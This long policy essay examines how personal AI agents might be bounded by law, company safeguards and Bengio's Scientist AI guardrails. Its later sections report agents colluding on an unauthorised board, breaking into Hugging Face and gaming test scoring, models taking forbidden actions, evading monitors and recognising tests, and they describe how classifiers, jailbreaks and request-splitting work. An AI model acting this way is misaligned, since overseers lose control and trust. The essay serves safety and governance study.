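Most of this work concerns bargaining between people who are willing to bargain. Tools for checking another agent's claims could also help enforce the law. But an agent that negotiates securely and reports honestly could still be working for someone who wants to buy a pathogen.

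### Where bargaining stops

Krier accepts that his system can do little about such a person. A fee works on the haulier because the haulier wants to deliver goods and can deliver them another way. Someone who plans to release a pathogen wants the harm itself, could never compensate the victims and may not expect to live long enough to pay. Victims could offer money to prevent the release, but that would encourage others to make the same threat.

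In Krier's scheme, the state's first job is therefore to protect people from violence. Krier would have it set absolute limits on what agents may do, to guard against what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin". The state must also run the courts, because otherwise a haulier could agree to the clean air fee and then refuse to pay it. Krier wants a leaner state that guarantees this framework and leaves most bargaining to agents. He rejects both a government monopoly on advanced AI and the libertarian view that society could do without a state.

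### Three layers and two requests

Krier calls his scheme "Matryoshkan alignment" because the limits on an agent are nested like Russian dolls. The outermost layer is the law, which applies to every agent. Inside it are the terms of the company that provides the agent. A company may bar its agent from discussing topics that it thinks would damage its brand, and a customer who finds this too restrictive can switch to a competitor. The innermost layer is the user, whom the agent serves as a tireless personal advocate within the other two limits.

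Suppose a user asks for help with a loud party on Saturday night. The law allows parties up to a certain noise level. The provider doesn't object to parties, though it might refuse to write obscene invitations, in which case the user could try another provider. Within these limits, the agent is free to do what the user wants. It offers the neighbours £10 each, learns that one of them has a newborn, and agrees to turn the music down at 11.

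Now suppose the user asks the agent to obtain materials for a biological weapon. The law forbids it, so the request should be blocked, whatever the provider's terms allow and however much the user would pay. Competition between providers, which Krier counts on to make agents loyal, must not weaken this limit, or customers who want dangerous help will move to a company that gives it.

Krier says that an agent cannot be a tool for crime any more than a word processor can give its owner immunity for writing a fraudulent cheque. The comparison shows a gap in his argument, because a word processor still prints the cheque and the law punishes the forger later. This may be good enough for fraud, but convicting the person who started a pandemic doesn't undo it. The law can work as an outer limit on catastrophic requests only if the agent itself refuses them.

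### Agents that refuse illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose law-following agents, which are loyal to their principals but refuse to obey illegal orders or to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They would impose legal duties on the agents directly, without giving them rights or making them legal persons. Their main concern is future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer.

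An intent-aligned agent follows the law only if its principal wants it to. If the principal prefers crime, it becomes what O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman". A good henchman avoids crimes that would probably land its principal in court and commits the ones that look worth the risk. A human employee with the same orders might refuse out of conscience or fear of prison. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an outside evaluation of their proposal, quotes their point about the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. That law developed on the assumption that agents have their own duty to obey the law and answer for breaking it, which does not fit a merely obedient AI.

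Law-following also differs from value alignment. O'Keefe and colleagues recall that in 2024 Google's Gemini image generator drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and critics accused AI companies of building in their employees' politics. They argue that law has more legitimacy in a republic than any other single source of values. People largely agree on where to find the law, and courts can settle disputes about what it means.

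The agents would not have to obey every law. *Law-Following AI 1* (2022), O'Keefe's early version of the idea, asked only for obedience to some defined set of rules. The later proposal gives priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law, and to basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence. Today's models can read ordinary legal texts with some reliability, so engineers would not need to translate each law into code. In doubtful cases an agent might predict how a court would rule, without counting on bribes, hidden evidence or a presidential pardon. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the details open, partly because some rules that bind governments rarely come before a court.

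With a personal AI, the law is most needed when the user wants something nearly everyone else would forbid. One reader of the 2022 version objected that an AI that follows human preferences will obey a law anyway if the law is obviously a good idea. That may be true of an AI that takes everyone's preferences into account, but a personal AI follows its user's preferences.

O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident about government agents. They would require tests before a government could deploy agents in roles where lawless behaviour could endanger life or liberty. They are unsure what to require of private users and companies, which is reasonable, since strict licensing could restrict personal freedom and slow innovation. But Nielsen's doomsday cultist is a private user, so a common layer would need to cover private agents too, at least for a few catastrophic crimes.

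Courts could instead hold people liable after their agents cause harm. More than 40 scholars discussed this at a Cambridge workshop in August 2025, which ARIA helped support. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) report that participants disagreed about how well liability would work against private actors. Sceptics noted that insurance does not seem to have improved companies' cybersecurity much, and feared the same with AI. Few disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. The case against relying on liability to prevent catastrophes is simpler, because nobody could pay for the damage from a pandemic and the threat of a lawsuit would not deter people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual".

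Refusal in advance also depends on suitable laws. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that actions that are harmless when people take them may be dangerous when superhuman agents take them at great speed and scale. Many crimes also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to AI. An agent that orders one piece of laboratory equipment may intend no harm and not know its user's plan. Legislators would have to decide in advance which steps are too dangerous to allow without a licence. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt by itself.

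### Tracing an agent to a person

Some people will use henchmen despite the law, so the authorities need a way to find out who is responsible for an agent's actions. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI agent speed up his home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and works with agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, one gave a name that nobody recognises, and no one can say which of them broke in or on whose behalf.

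Arbel and colleagues use "thin identity" to mean a link between each of an agent's actions and a human principal. They compare it to the rules requiring banks to verify their customers' identities. Without this link, a court can't begin to ask whether anyone was careless or malicious. People have a reason to hide it, since owning an agent may make them liable. Copying an agent is also millions of times easier than stealing a person's identity.

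Identifying agents could also help prevent harm. A company that makes DNA to order, for example, could sell dangerous sequences only to agents with a verified link to a licensed laboratory, so the cultist would have to find a careless seller as well as a henchman. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly suggest that governments' AI agents could refuse to deal with agents that can't prove they are law-following.

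But a record that links everything agents do to named people would be very useful to a government that wanted to watch its opponents. Krier wants users to have complete privacy and control over what their agents learn about them. The zero-knowledge proofs that Buterin favours might let an agent prove that a person is responsible for it without naming that person. To help police after a crime, though, somebody would have to be able to reveal the name.

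Arbel and colleagues think human liability is not enough, because agents will sometimes do harm that even a careful owner could not have predicted. They also want "thick identity", which would identify lasting AI entities with stable goals that the law can punish or reward directly. They propose the "A-corp", a corporation that humans own and AIs run. It could own property, make contracts and face lawsuits, and each of its actions would need a secure digital certificate. AIs that needed the corporation's money and computing power would have a reason to obey the law, even if they didn't care about the law itself, because fines would leave them with less of both.

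This gives AIs the same motive as a careful henchman, who obeys the law when he expects to lose more than he gains by breaking it. It could work well for everyday harms, where fines can be large and detection likely. It is a poor defence against a catastrophe that would kill everyone and leave no courts to punish it. O'Keefe's kind of agent is safer in that case, if engineers can build one that refuses to commit a crime even when it expects to go unpunished. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current alignment methods offer no strong guarantee of this.

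### What refusal can prevent

A law-following assistant can stop an attack while the user is still planning it and asking for help, much earlier than air filters or wastewater tests can. But the user may hide the plan by giving each step to a different assistant and making each request look like ordinary research. The law can require assistants to refuse to help with the most dangerous steps whatever the user's reason, but a legitimate vaccine laboratory may need some of the same help.

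An attacker can also look for an assistant that doesn't follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a market for these henchmen, and altered open-weight models would be another source. In the earlier illustration, a billion users made about a thousand attempts a year. If 99% of assistants followed the law and attackers used whichever one they happened to have, about ten attempts would go ahead. But attackers would search for the other 1%, and if henchmen were easy to find, most of the thousand attempts might go ahead. The number that go ahead therefore depends more on how hard it is to get a henchman than on how many assistants refuse.

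Suppressing henchmen would require police and courts. O'Keefe and colleagues consider AI chips that run only certified agents, and penalties for people who develop, possess, deploy or use henchmen. They also argue that reliable law-following agents would give governments less reason to watch private citizens. This is plausible for people who use such agents, but the search for the remaining henchmen could be intrusive, particularly if one of them could help start a pandemic.

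### Whose law applies across borders

Krier writes mostly about "the state", but an agent may deal with several. Its user, provider and computers may be in three different countries, and it may order DNA from a fourth. If it followed only the law of its user's country, a country with weak rules could become a base for attackers. If it followed the strictest of the four countries' laws, a government that bans criticism of its leader could silence people elsewhere.

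Catastrophic weapons are the easiest case because almost every country has joined the treaty that bans biological weapons. An agent could follow a short list of prohibitions that nearly all states share and apply local law to everything else. Governments would still have to agree on the details, and some might exempt their own armed forces.

Enforcing legal limits on agents is harder than agreeing on them. Arbel and colleagues note that an agent's principal may be outside a court's jurisdiction, and that companies run by AI could move to the country with the weakest rules. They think customer demand and legal requirements at chokepoints, such as access to American markets and computing power, can reduce this problem. That may work, but it would also let whoever controls the chokepoints decide what agents may do in other countries. If one government controls enough of the world's computing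 power, its law could become the outer limit for everyone.

### Obedience to bad laws

Some laws require people to do wrong. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made it a crime in the United States to help people escape from slavery, and a strictly law-following assistant would have refused to help anyone escape. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that immoral actions can be legal, and even compulsory, and that legal systems probably need some disobedience to improve. They assume a republic with elections and independent courts when they argue from legitimacy, so that argument gives little reason to want obedient agents under a dictator.

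Krier's middle layer would not help much in such a country, because every provider has to obey the same government. A dissident could choose among competing assistants, but all the legal ones would refuse to print her leaflets.

Bad laws would do even more harm if they required agents to act as well as refuse. An agent that refuses to print a dissident's leaflet still leaves her free to print it by hand, but one legally required to report her could put her in prison. O'Keefe and colleagues propose agents that refuse to break the law, but a government could make it illegal not to report dissidents.

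A much shorter list would reduce this danger. If the common layer covered only weapons of mass destruction and a few similar threats, an assistant could refuse to help with a plague and still help someone escape from an unjust government. It could also help with fraud, which ordinary policing would have to handle. This list would be narrower than Krier's outer doll, which covers crime in general, but it would fit the purpose of a common layer better. The difficulty is making sure governments keep it short.

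### A sovereign that can break its promises

The economist Daron Acemoglu calls one version of this difficulty the "political Coase theorem" problem. Two citizens can make a binding bargain because a court will enforce it, but no higher court can make a ruler keep a promise not to exploit power later. For example, a government might give residents the right to charge trucks for fumes, then give that right to the haulage companies after the residents have spent money on cleaner streets.

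Krier proposes two safeguards against this problem. First, agents would publicly record what everyone's rights are worth, so people could see exactly what the government had taken, which would make taking it politically riskier. Second, AI would audit public spending, look for corruption, settle disputes and detect when an industry has captured its regulator.

These safeguards could do a lot of good in a country where voters can remove the government and judges can rule against it. They are weaker where they are most needed, because a ruler who no longer fears elections may not care how clearly people can see the theft, and could order the auditing systems switched off. Krier recognises that the problem is tricky, and his tools make promises harder, but not impossible, to break.

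Law-following agents inside the government would add a more direct check. A president who wanted to arrest opponents illegally would need people or machines to carry out the order, and law-following machines would refuse. "AI 2027", which O'Keefe and colleagues cite, makes a similar suggestion: train military AI not to help with coups, and perhaps to stay out of constitutional crises altogether. Law-following agents could protect citizens from officials who break the law, but not from a ruler who can change it. Human police sometimes resign or delay enforcing a bad law, while law-following agents would enforce it as soon as it took effect.

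Whoever interprets the law would gain power too. In the United States, the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the branch's AI agents could refuse to follow such an interpretation. They also worry that a single district judge might change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. They suggest sending such cases first to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. A random panel would limit the influence of one eccentric judge but offer little protection against a government that had appointed most of the country's judges.

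## Safeguards run by AI companies in 2026

Law-following agents are still a proposal, but the companies behind the most capable assistants already block some requests under their own rules. Each company safeguards only its own products, mainly against users who want help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and lets customers do most other things. These safeguards are the closest thing in use to a common layer for everyone's AI, although nobody planned them as one. The companies have published a good deal about how the safeguards work and how often they fail.

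The best-documented case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It is the first model that OpenAI rates "Critical" for cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes a test in which Astra spent 29 hours breaking into a web browser that lacked some of its usual protections, then 12 more adapting the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security firm, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. Despite the Critical rating, OpenAI released Astra to the public, and it relies on safeguards to keep the model's most dangerous abilities from most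 users.

### From a request to a refusal

OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse requests for help producing large amounts of a toxin. A user can't cancel this rule by telling Astra to ignore it, because system instructions and those of any business that builds a product on Astra take priority over the user's. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra followed this order of priority 99.99% of the time.

The user may instead disguise the request as coursework. OpenAI also runs classifiers, which are programs that sort content into categories. In every conversation, a fast classifier checks for potentially dangerous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It sends any matches to a slower model, which compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is too high. In higher-risk settings, other classifiers check Astra's internal activity for patterns that suggest it is about to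 produce harmful text. If they find any, the answer stops appearing on the user's screen until a separate check determines whether to release the rest.

If a user keeps trying, OpenAI can watch the account more closely, make Astra refuse more of the user's requests, cut off access to sensitive abilities, or ban the account.

These layers work best if they make different mistakes. Two layers that each miss one dangerous request in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten if the same tricks work on both. OpenAI therefore trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers.

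OpenAI doesn't expect to catch every dangerous answer. It reasons that a novice trying to make a known pathogen would need tailored help at many steps, so one missed answer matters little if refusals, blocks and bans keep interrupting the work. This is reasonable for a novice, but less so for an expert who lacks one crucial piece of advice. OpenAI is still working out safeguards for future models that could help an expert create a new pathogen. To catch cyber attacks that people split across several accounts and products, OpenAI now lets its monitors see more of what high-risk users do, but it can't see what those users ask another company's assistant.

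### How often the safeguards fail

OpenAI tested Astra, without its classifiers, on prompts that other AI systems had written to trick earlier models. Astra refused 91.5% of those about cyber attacks and 98.2% of those about the most severe biological risks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59% and 10.3%, respectively. The comparison favors Astra because the attacks targeted older models, but half the prompts came from an attacking system that was not used in Astra's training, which makes the improvement more convincing.

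An outside test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave a lower figure. Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

A layer that stopped only 83% of the thousand yearly attempts in the earlier illustration would let 170 through. However, the refusal rate for single questions doesn't measure the share of attacks that fail, because an attack may need dozens of answers, and some of the answers counted against Astra may have been of little use to an attacker.

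The greater danger is a universal jailbreak, a trick that works for many different forbidden requests, because one person can find it and share it with everyone else. OpenAI thinks some probably exist for any model of this kind and tries to make them hard to find. One part of its automated search used about 200,000 hours of AI chip time, or roughly 23 years on a single chip. The search found new tricks that got the model to help with cyber attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside firms also looked and found nothing that met the criteria for a serious jailbreak. All these searchers had information about the safeguards that ordinary users lack, so attackers will find the work harder, but they can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale.

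### One model, several levels of access

Much of what attackers want is also useful to people who protect computers. A security engineer who finds a flaw may need to write a working attack to learn whether it is serious. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting frequent refusals from the leading models.

OpenAI runs Daybreak, a programme that gives approved cyber defenders fewer restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), most of them start with Daybreak Blue, which offers general-purpose models with looser safeguards. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security research. Applicants must prove who they are, accept limits on what they do and let OpenAI monitor their work. Since September 2026, individual members have also needed a hardware security key,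 so that a stolen password alone isn't enough to use their access.

How much a model will do depends heavily on the user's level of access. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with public safeguards completed 2.4% of requests for an attack that proves a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For simulated attacks on a client's systems, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Blue still blocks most of the riskiest work. On a set of advanced requests, such as linking several flaws into one attack, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with public safeguards and 2% with Blue, while the special model in Daybreak Red completed 95%.

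Anthropic divides its customers in a similar way. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards against high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has fewer restrictions, and TechSpot reports that Anthropic reserves it for approved organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

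With the previous version, Fable 5, Anthropic sent questions that touched on certain risky topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing to answer them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists certain questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry among the triggers, along with attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. Anthropic said in June that the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests.

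A safeguard that is triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions can still affect many innocent people. Suppose it is triggered in 4% of a million sessions, and only one of the million involves somebody planning an attack. Then at least 39,999 of the 40,000 flagged sessions are false alarms. Giving an innocent user a weaker answer is tolerable, but banning them or calling the police would not be. Companies can therefore use a very sensitive test to decide which model answers, but they need much better evidence before they punish anyone.

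These tiers depart from the idea that everyone should have an equally capable assistant. A large bank's security team may get the stronger version while a volunteer who maintains widely used software waits for approval. Unequal access is defensible for a few dangerous skills, especially if the people given those skills use them to protect everyone else, but it lets a company decide who counts as a defender.

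### Who decides and who can object

Each company writes its own safety policies and decides when a model is safe enough to release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. Companies can act far faster than a legislature. A law passed in July 2026 would not have named anything OpenAI launched or described between 10 August and the end of September. In that time, the company opened the two Daybreak tiers, released Astra, added two cheaper models under the safeguards it had designed for the GPT-5.6 family, and described dots, a new kind of always-on agent that runs on Astra.

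If OpenAI's monitor pauses an agent because the agent may be exceeding its instructions, a user of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex can sometimes review what happened and let the agent continue. If a business reaches the model through its own software, the task may simply stop. People whose legitimate research keeps triggering the safeguards can apply for trusted access. OpenAI can't always give a detailed reason for stopping a task, partly because it promises some customers not to retain their data.

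None of these options lets a user appeal to anyone independent of the company. A court could decide that a rule was unjust, but an employee reviewing an account mainly checks whether the user broke it. Krier's middle layer, provider terms, relies on users being able to switch to a competitor. Switching helps when only one company has the rule, but it does little for a vaccine researcher if every major company blocks the same work.

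### How long before open models catch up

The safeguards become much less effective once somebody publishes an open-weight model with similar abilities, because people can run it privately and alter it. The companies' restrictions may therefore only delay misuse until an open model matches the closed one.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts this lag at about four months on average. It combines results from many tests into one score for each model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open model with the highest score and found the last date on which the best model available was not clearly better. This test was lenient, since the open model only had to come out ahead in 5% of simulated reruns of the data. When Epoch required the open model to have a higher score outright, the lag was six months. Epoch thinks its method may understate the lag,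 because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best systems.

General ability may be a poor guide to hacking ability, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured directly. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the strongest open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. AISI also tested models on simulated company networks. On one that required a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It is less confident in the seven-month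 figure because it had fewer networks than short tasks, and none of the networks had active defenders.

Later results fit the upper end of that range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag in cyber abilities, based on the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model. British and American government testers also examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, and that it helped with attacks without objecting. AISI warns that its measurements can't show whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

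### What defenders can do with the time

A few months can be very useful if defenders have the stronger model and use it to repair software. Suppose they fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months. Then 25% would still be exposed after four months and about 9% after seven. If ten million systems were vulnerable at the start, the three extra months between months four and seven would protect about 1.6 million more.

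| Months until an open model catches up | Still exposed if half are fixed every two months | Still exposed if half are fixed every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 50% |
| 7 | 9% | 30% |
| 10 | 3% | 18% |

As the table shows, slow repairs can leave as many systems exposed as a short lag does. Defenders who take four months to fix half the systems have more still exposed after seven months than faster defenders have after four. The calculation assumes that repairs begin at once and that every system is maintained. If 5% of systems never get an update, about 13% are still exposed after seven months.

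The repairs can even help attackers, because a published fix reveals where the flaw was and ordinary users may not receive the update for some time. Epoch AI reported in late October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with an open model may therefore not need to find new flaws. Unlike a longer lag between closed and open models, faster delivery of updates would close the gap between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers.

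The example also doesn't apply to biology, where defences such as air filters take far longer to install than a software patch. If an open model could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, a delay of that length would help only where the defences Buterin describes were already nearly ready.

### Hugging Face and failures that copies share

Company safeguards also have to restrain the AI itself. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed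 mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

If 1,200 agents each had an independent 1% chance of misbehaving, about 12 would. When 700 do, the likely cause is something they share. These agents came from one developer, faced the same test and could influence each other through the board, so the incident alone can't show which of these factors mattered most.

OpenAI later tested some of this separately by letting agents find a message board that seemed to belong to other agents. Of the runs where GPT-5.6 Sol found the board, it tried to talk to the other agents in 84% and took a forbidden action in 52%. Astra tried to talk to them in 27% and took no forbidden action. In OpenAI's simulation of the original hacking test, run without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted systems outside its task in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra seems much better behaved,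 though it showed signs of recognising a test more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI cautions that a model's lack of failures in tests doesn't prove it is reliable elsewhere.

OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the July attack. It still paused some training for two weeks, then added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop an agent that exceeds its instructions. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so the agent may do some harm before the monitor reacts. OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade such monitors when testers tell it to, and that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating plans in its reasoning.

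The incident suggests that giving many people AI may not spread the risk of failure if they all use the same model. A million copies of one assistant can serve a million different people, but a hidden flaw could make them all fail on the same day. Suppose every model has a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If everyone uses the same model, there is a 1% chance that all the assistants are flawed. With 12 unrelated models, there is about an 11% chance that at least one is flawed, but almost no chance that they all are. Variety therefore makes some failure more likely but leaves more sound assistants to respond to it. If one failure can kill everyone before the other assistants react, variety makes matters worse.

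The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The open model therefore provided one kind of protection, although it weakens another.

### The White House accord and its auditors

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026).

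An auditor with enough access could check much of what the companies now report about themselves. It could send its own dangerous and harmless requests to a model, as SecureBio did, and compare the results with the published figures. It could check whether approved defenders are in fact defenders, and whether the company's leaders overruled their safety staff before a release. It could also look for exceptions, such as a senior employee using an unrestricted model with no monitoring. Conversations that the company has promised not to keep would be harder to review.

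The accord gives auditors no obvious way to make a company act on what they find. Publicity might be enough when a company has been careless, since customers and investors would notice. It is a weaker remedy if the company thinks it would lose its lead over rivals by fixing the problem. An audit of six companies also wouldn't cover what people do with open models from elsewhere. The Next Web reports a similar gap in a separate White House framework, under which officials review some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly not open ones.

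### Power without force

A company can refuse requests and close accounts, but these measures don't stop a rival from selling a less careful assistant, a government from building its own, or a criminal from running an open model at home. Stopping them would require pressure from governments or control over the hardware, such as locks built into AI chips.

A company does have power over its own customers, and it could use the same classifiers for other purposes. It could retrain a system that recognises questions about toxins to recognise plans for a labour strike, or extend its bans for repeated hacking attempts to cover repeated criticism of an official. The company could also keep the unrestricted model for itself or a favoured government while everyone else used the weaker version. Restrictions on public users do not prevent this, because the company applies them and can lift them.

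Competition and open models both limit this kind of abuse. A dissident whom every company refused could run an open model a few months behind the best on a computer that none of them controlled, but so could a terrorist. As long as open models stay this close behind, neither the companies' protection against misuse nor their power over users can be complete. A design that removed this alternative would strengthen both.

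## Several public laboratories building defensive AI: Yoshua Bengio's network

AI companies choose what to block, and their safeguards can't stop a dangerous model that somebody else has built. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) proposed that democracies prepare for such models together, with public laboratories in several countries developing AI to defend humanity against "rogue AIs". This is his term for powerful systems that try to carry out harmful goals, whether or not a person intended the harm. It would cover both an obedient assistant used by Nielsen's cultist and a system that had escaped its makers' control.

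Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, calls this a Plan B. He wants regulation too, but expects some countries to have weak rules, some companies and armies to cut corners, and terrorists to ignore the law. He thinks that if the attacker is smarter than any human, the defenders will need AI that is too.

The laboratories would work only on defence, so people would still get their assistants from companies and open-source projects. Bengio shares the worry behind giving everyone personal AI, though he doesn't argue for doing so. He warns that licensing rules and limits on open-source AI could leave a few laboratories with dangerous power. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), he names three catastrophic risks: chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and rogue AI.

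### Why several laboratories

Bengio fears what would happen if a single democracy controlled the most advanced AI and then stopped being a democracy. If several countries had laboratories at about the same level, the others could keep that country in check. They could also respond if one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, because that AI would face several good systems at least as capable as itself. He expects research to go faster too, since groups trying different approaches can build on each other's results.

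Each laboratory would be an independent nonprofit, because investors would push a company to win market share and the safest AI may be hard to sell. For example, a system that can't act on its own is safer but has fewer commercial uses. Governments would provide most of the money, but Bengio worries that they might use the research to dominate other countries or their own political opponents. So he wants the member countries to negotiate the funding together and forbid the laboratories from using AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the work, set safety standards and perhaps pool computing power. A link to the United Nations would help stop a few rich countries from keeping all the power.

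### What the laboratories would share

The laboratories would share their progress with each other but keep their defensive methods secret from everyone else, so that attackers couldn't design ways around them. They would also keep secret any discovery that made AI more capable. In comments to an American government advisory committee, Bengio compared them to academic laboratories that do classified research. Bengio's laboratories would pass on safe by-products, such as medical applications, to universities and industry. They would probably share some safety methods with every country, including those outside the network.

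Bengio expects rogue AIs to be built from the latest published research, so the network could stay ahead by not publishing its own. This made more sense when universities published most of the advances. Today private companies have the best AI, and open models follow within months. The network's secrecy wouldn't slow down the companies or the open models, so its laboratories would have to keep up with the companies or persuade them to hand over their models.

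### An AI that predicts and doesn't act

In 2023 Bengio admitted that nobody knew how to build a defensive AI that was sure not to go rogue itself. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a possible answer, a "Scientist AI" that develops theories to explain its data and estimates how likely a statement is to be true. They say an agent needs intelligence, goals and ways of affecting the world. A Scientist AI would have a great deal of intelligence and as little as possible of the other two.

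Today's AI assistants learn from human writing and then from rewards for answers that people like. Bengio and his colleagues think both steps can give a system goals that nobody intended. It could pick up a desire to survive and a willingness to deceive from human writing, and it could learn to flatter because people reward flattery.

Developers would change the training in two ways. First, they would label most text as a record of what somebody said. If a blogger writes that a vaccine is dangerous, the system learns that the blogger made this claim and separately estimates whether it is true. Second, they would train the system on a fixed dataset and never reward it for what happens after people hear its answers. Otherwise, a system rewarded for accurate election forecasts might learn to publish forecasts that sway voters.

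### Checking one action

A Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for a personal assistant. When the assistant proposes an action, the Scientist AI considers the plausible meanings of a safety rule and estimates the chance that the action would break the rule under at least one of them. If the chance is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact rule for deciding whether to release an answer. People first define a harmful event. The system estimates the probability of that event if the answer is released and if it is withheld, then converts each probability, p, into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If releasing the answer raises the log-odds by at least a set amount, the system withholds it. The same comparison can work for actions, as long as there is a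 safe alternative.

Suppose the harmful event is an engineered pandemic within a year and the threshold is 0.69, so the guardrail blocks anything that at least doubles the odds. The probabilities below are invented.

| Proposed action | Risk without it | Risk with it | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order ordinary laboratory supplies | 10 in a million | 11 in a million | 0.10 | Approve |
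| Order DNA for an unverified buyer | 10 in a million | 100 in a million | 2.30 | Refuse |
| Place the same DNA order during a biological war | 10% | 10.009% | 0.001 | Approve |

The DNA order adds 90 in a million to the risk in both cases, but the guardrail approves it during the war because the risk is already high. Adding a limit on the absolute rise in risk would fix this.

An attacker could also divide the work into small steps. If each of ten steps multiplies the odds by 1.9, every step passes, but together they raise the risk from 10 in a million to about 0.6%. Bengio and his colleagues recognize this problem and suggest a total risk budget, but leave the details to future work. Enforcing a budget would also require a record of all ten steps, which no single guardrail has if the attacker spreads them across several assistants.

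### What the safety case covers

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and his colleagues also argue that training is very unlikely to produce a Scientist AI that is secretly dangerous. Among systems that score equally well in training, they take the share that would be dangerous before any training and multiply it by the most that training could increase that share. If at most one in a trillion is dangerous at the start and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of ending up with one is at most one in a billion. But nobody can calculate either number directly. Finding many dangerous systems would show that the estimates were too low, but they could still be too low even if nobody found any.

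The case for small numbers is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to approve the wrong reply 100 times for each of 100 users to cause severe harm on a large scale. If 1% of systems would make any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, 1 in 10<sup>20,000</sup> systems would make all 10,000. The paper assumes independence only for illustration.

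This reasoning is much less reassuring about a pandemic, because one mistaken approval might start one. The argument also covers only the danger that the system develops goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues exclude unintentional mistakes, deliberate misuse, and tampering with the training data. Mistakes and misuse are the main worries about a guardrail for obedient assistants, so even a complete proof would leave much of the problem unsolved.

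### What LawZero had built by late 2026

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to develop Scientist AI. He told Fortune (2026) he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. The evidence for this is mostly theoretical so far. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero proposes experiments to test the assumptions of its safety case.

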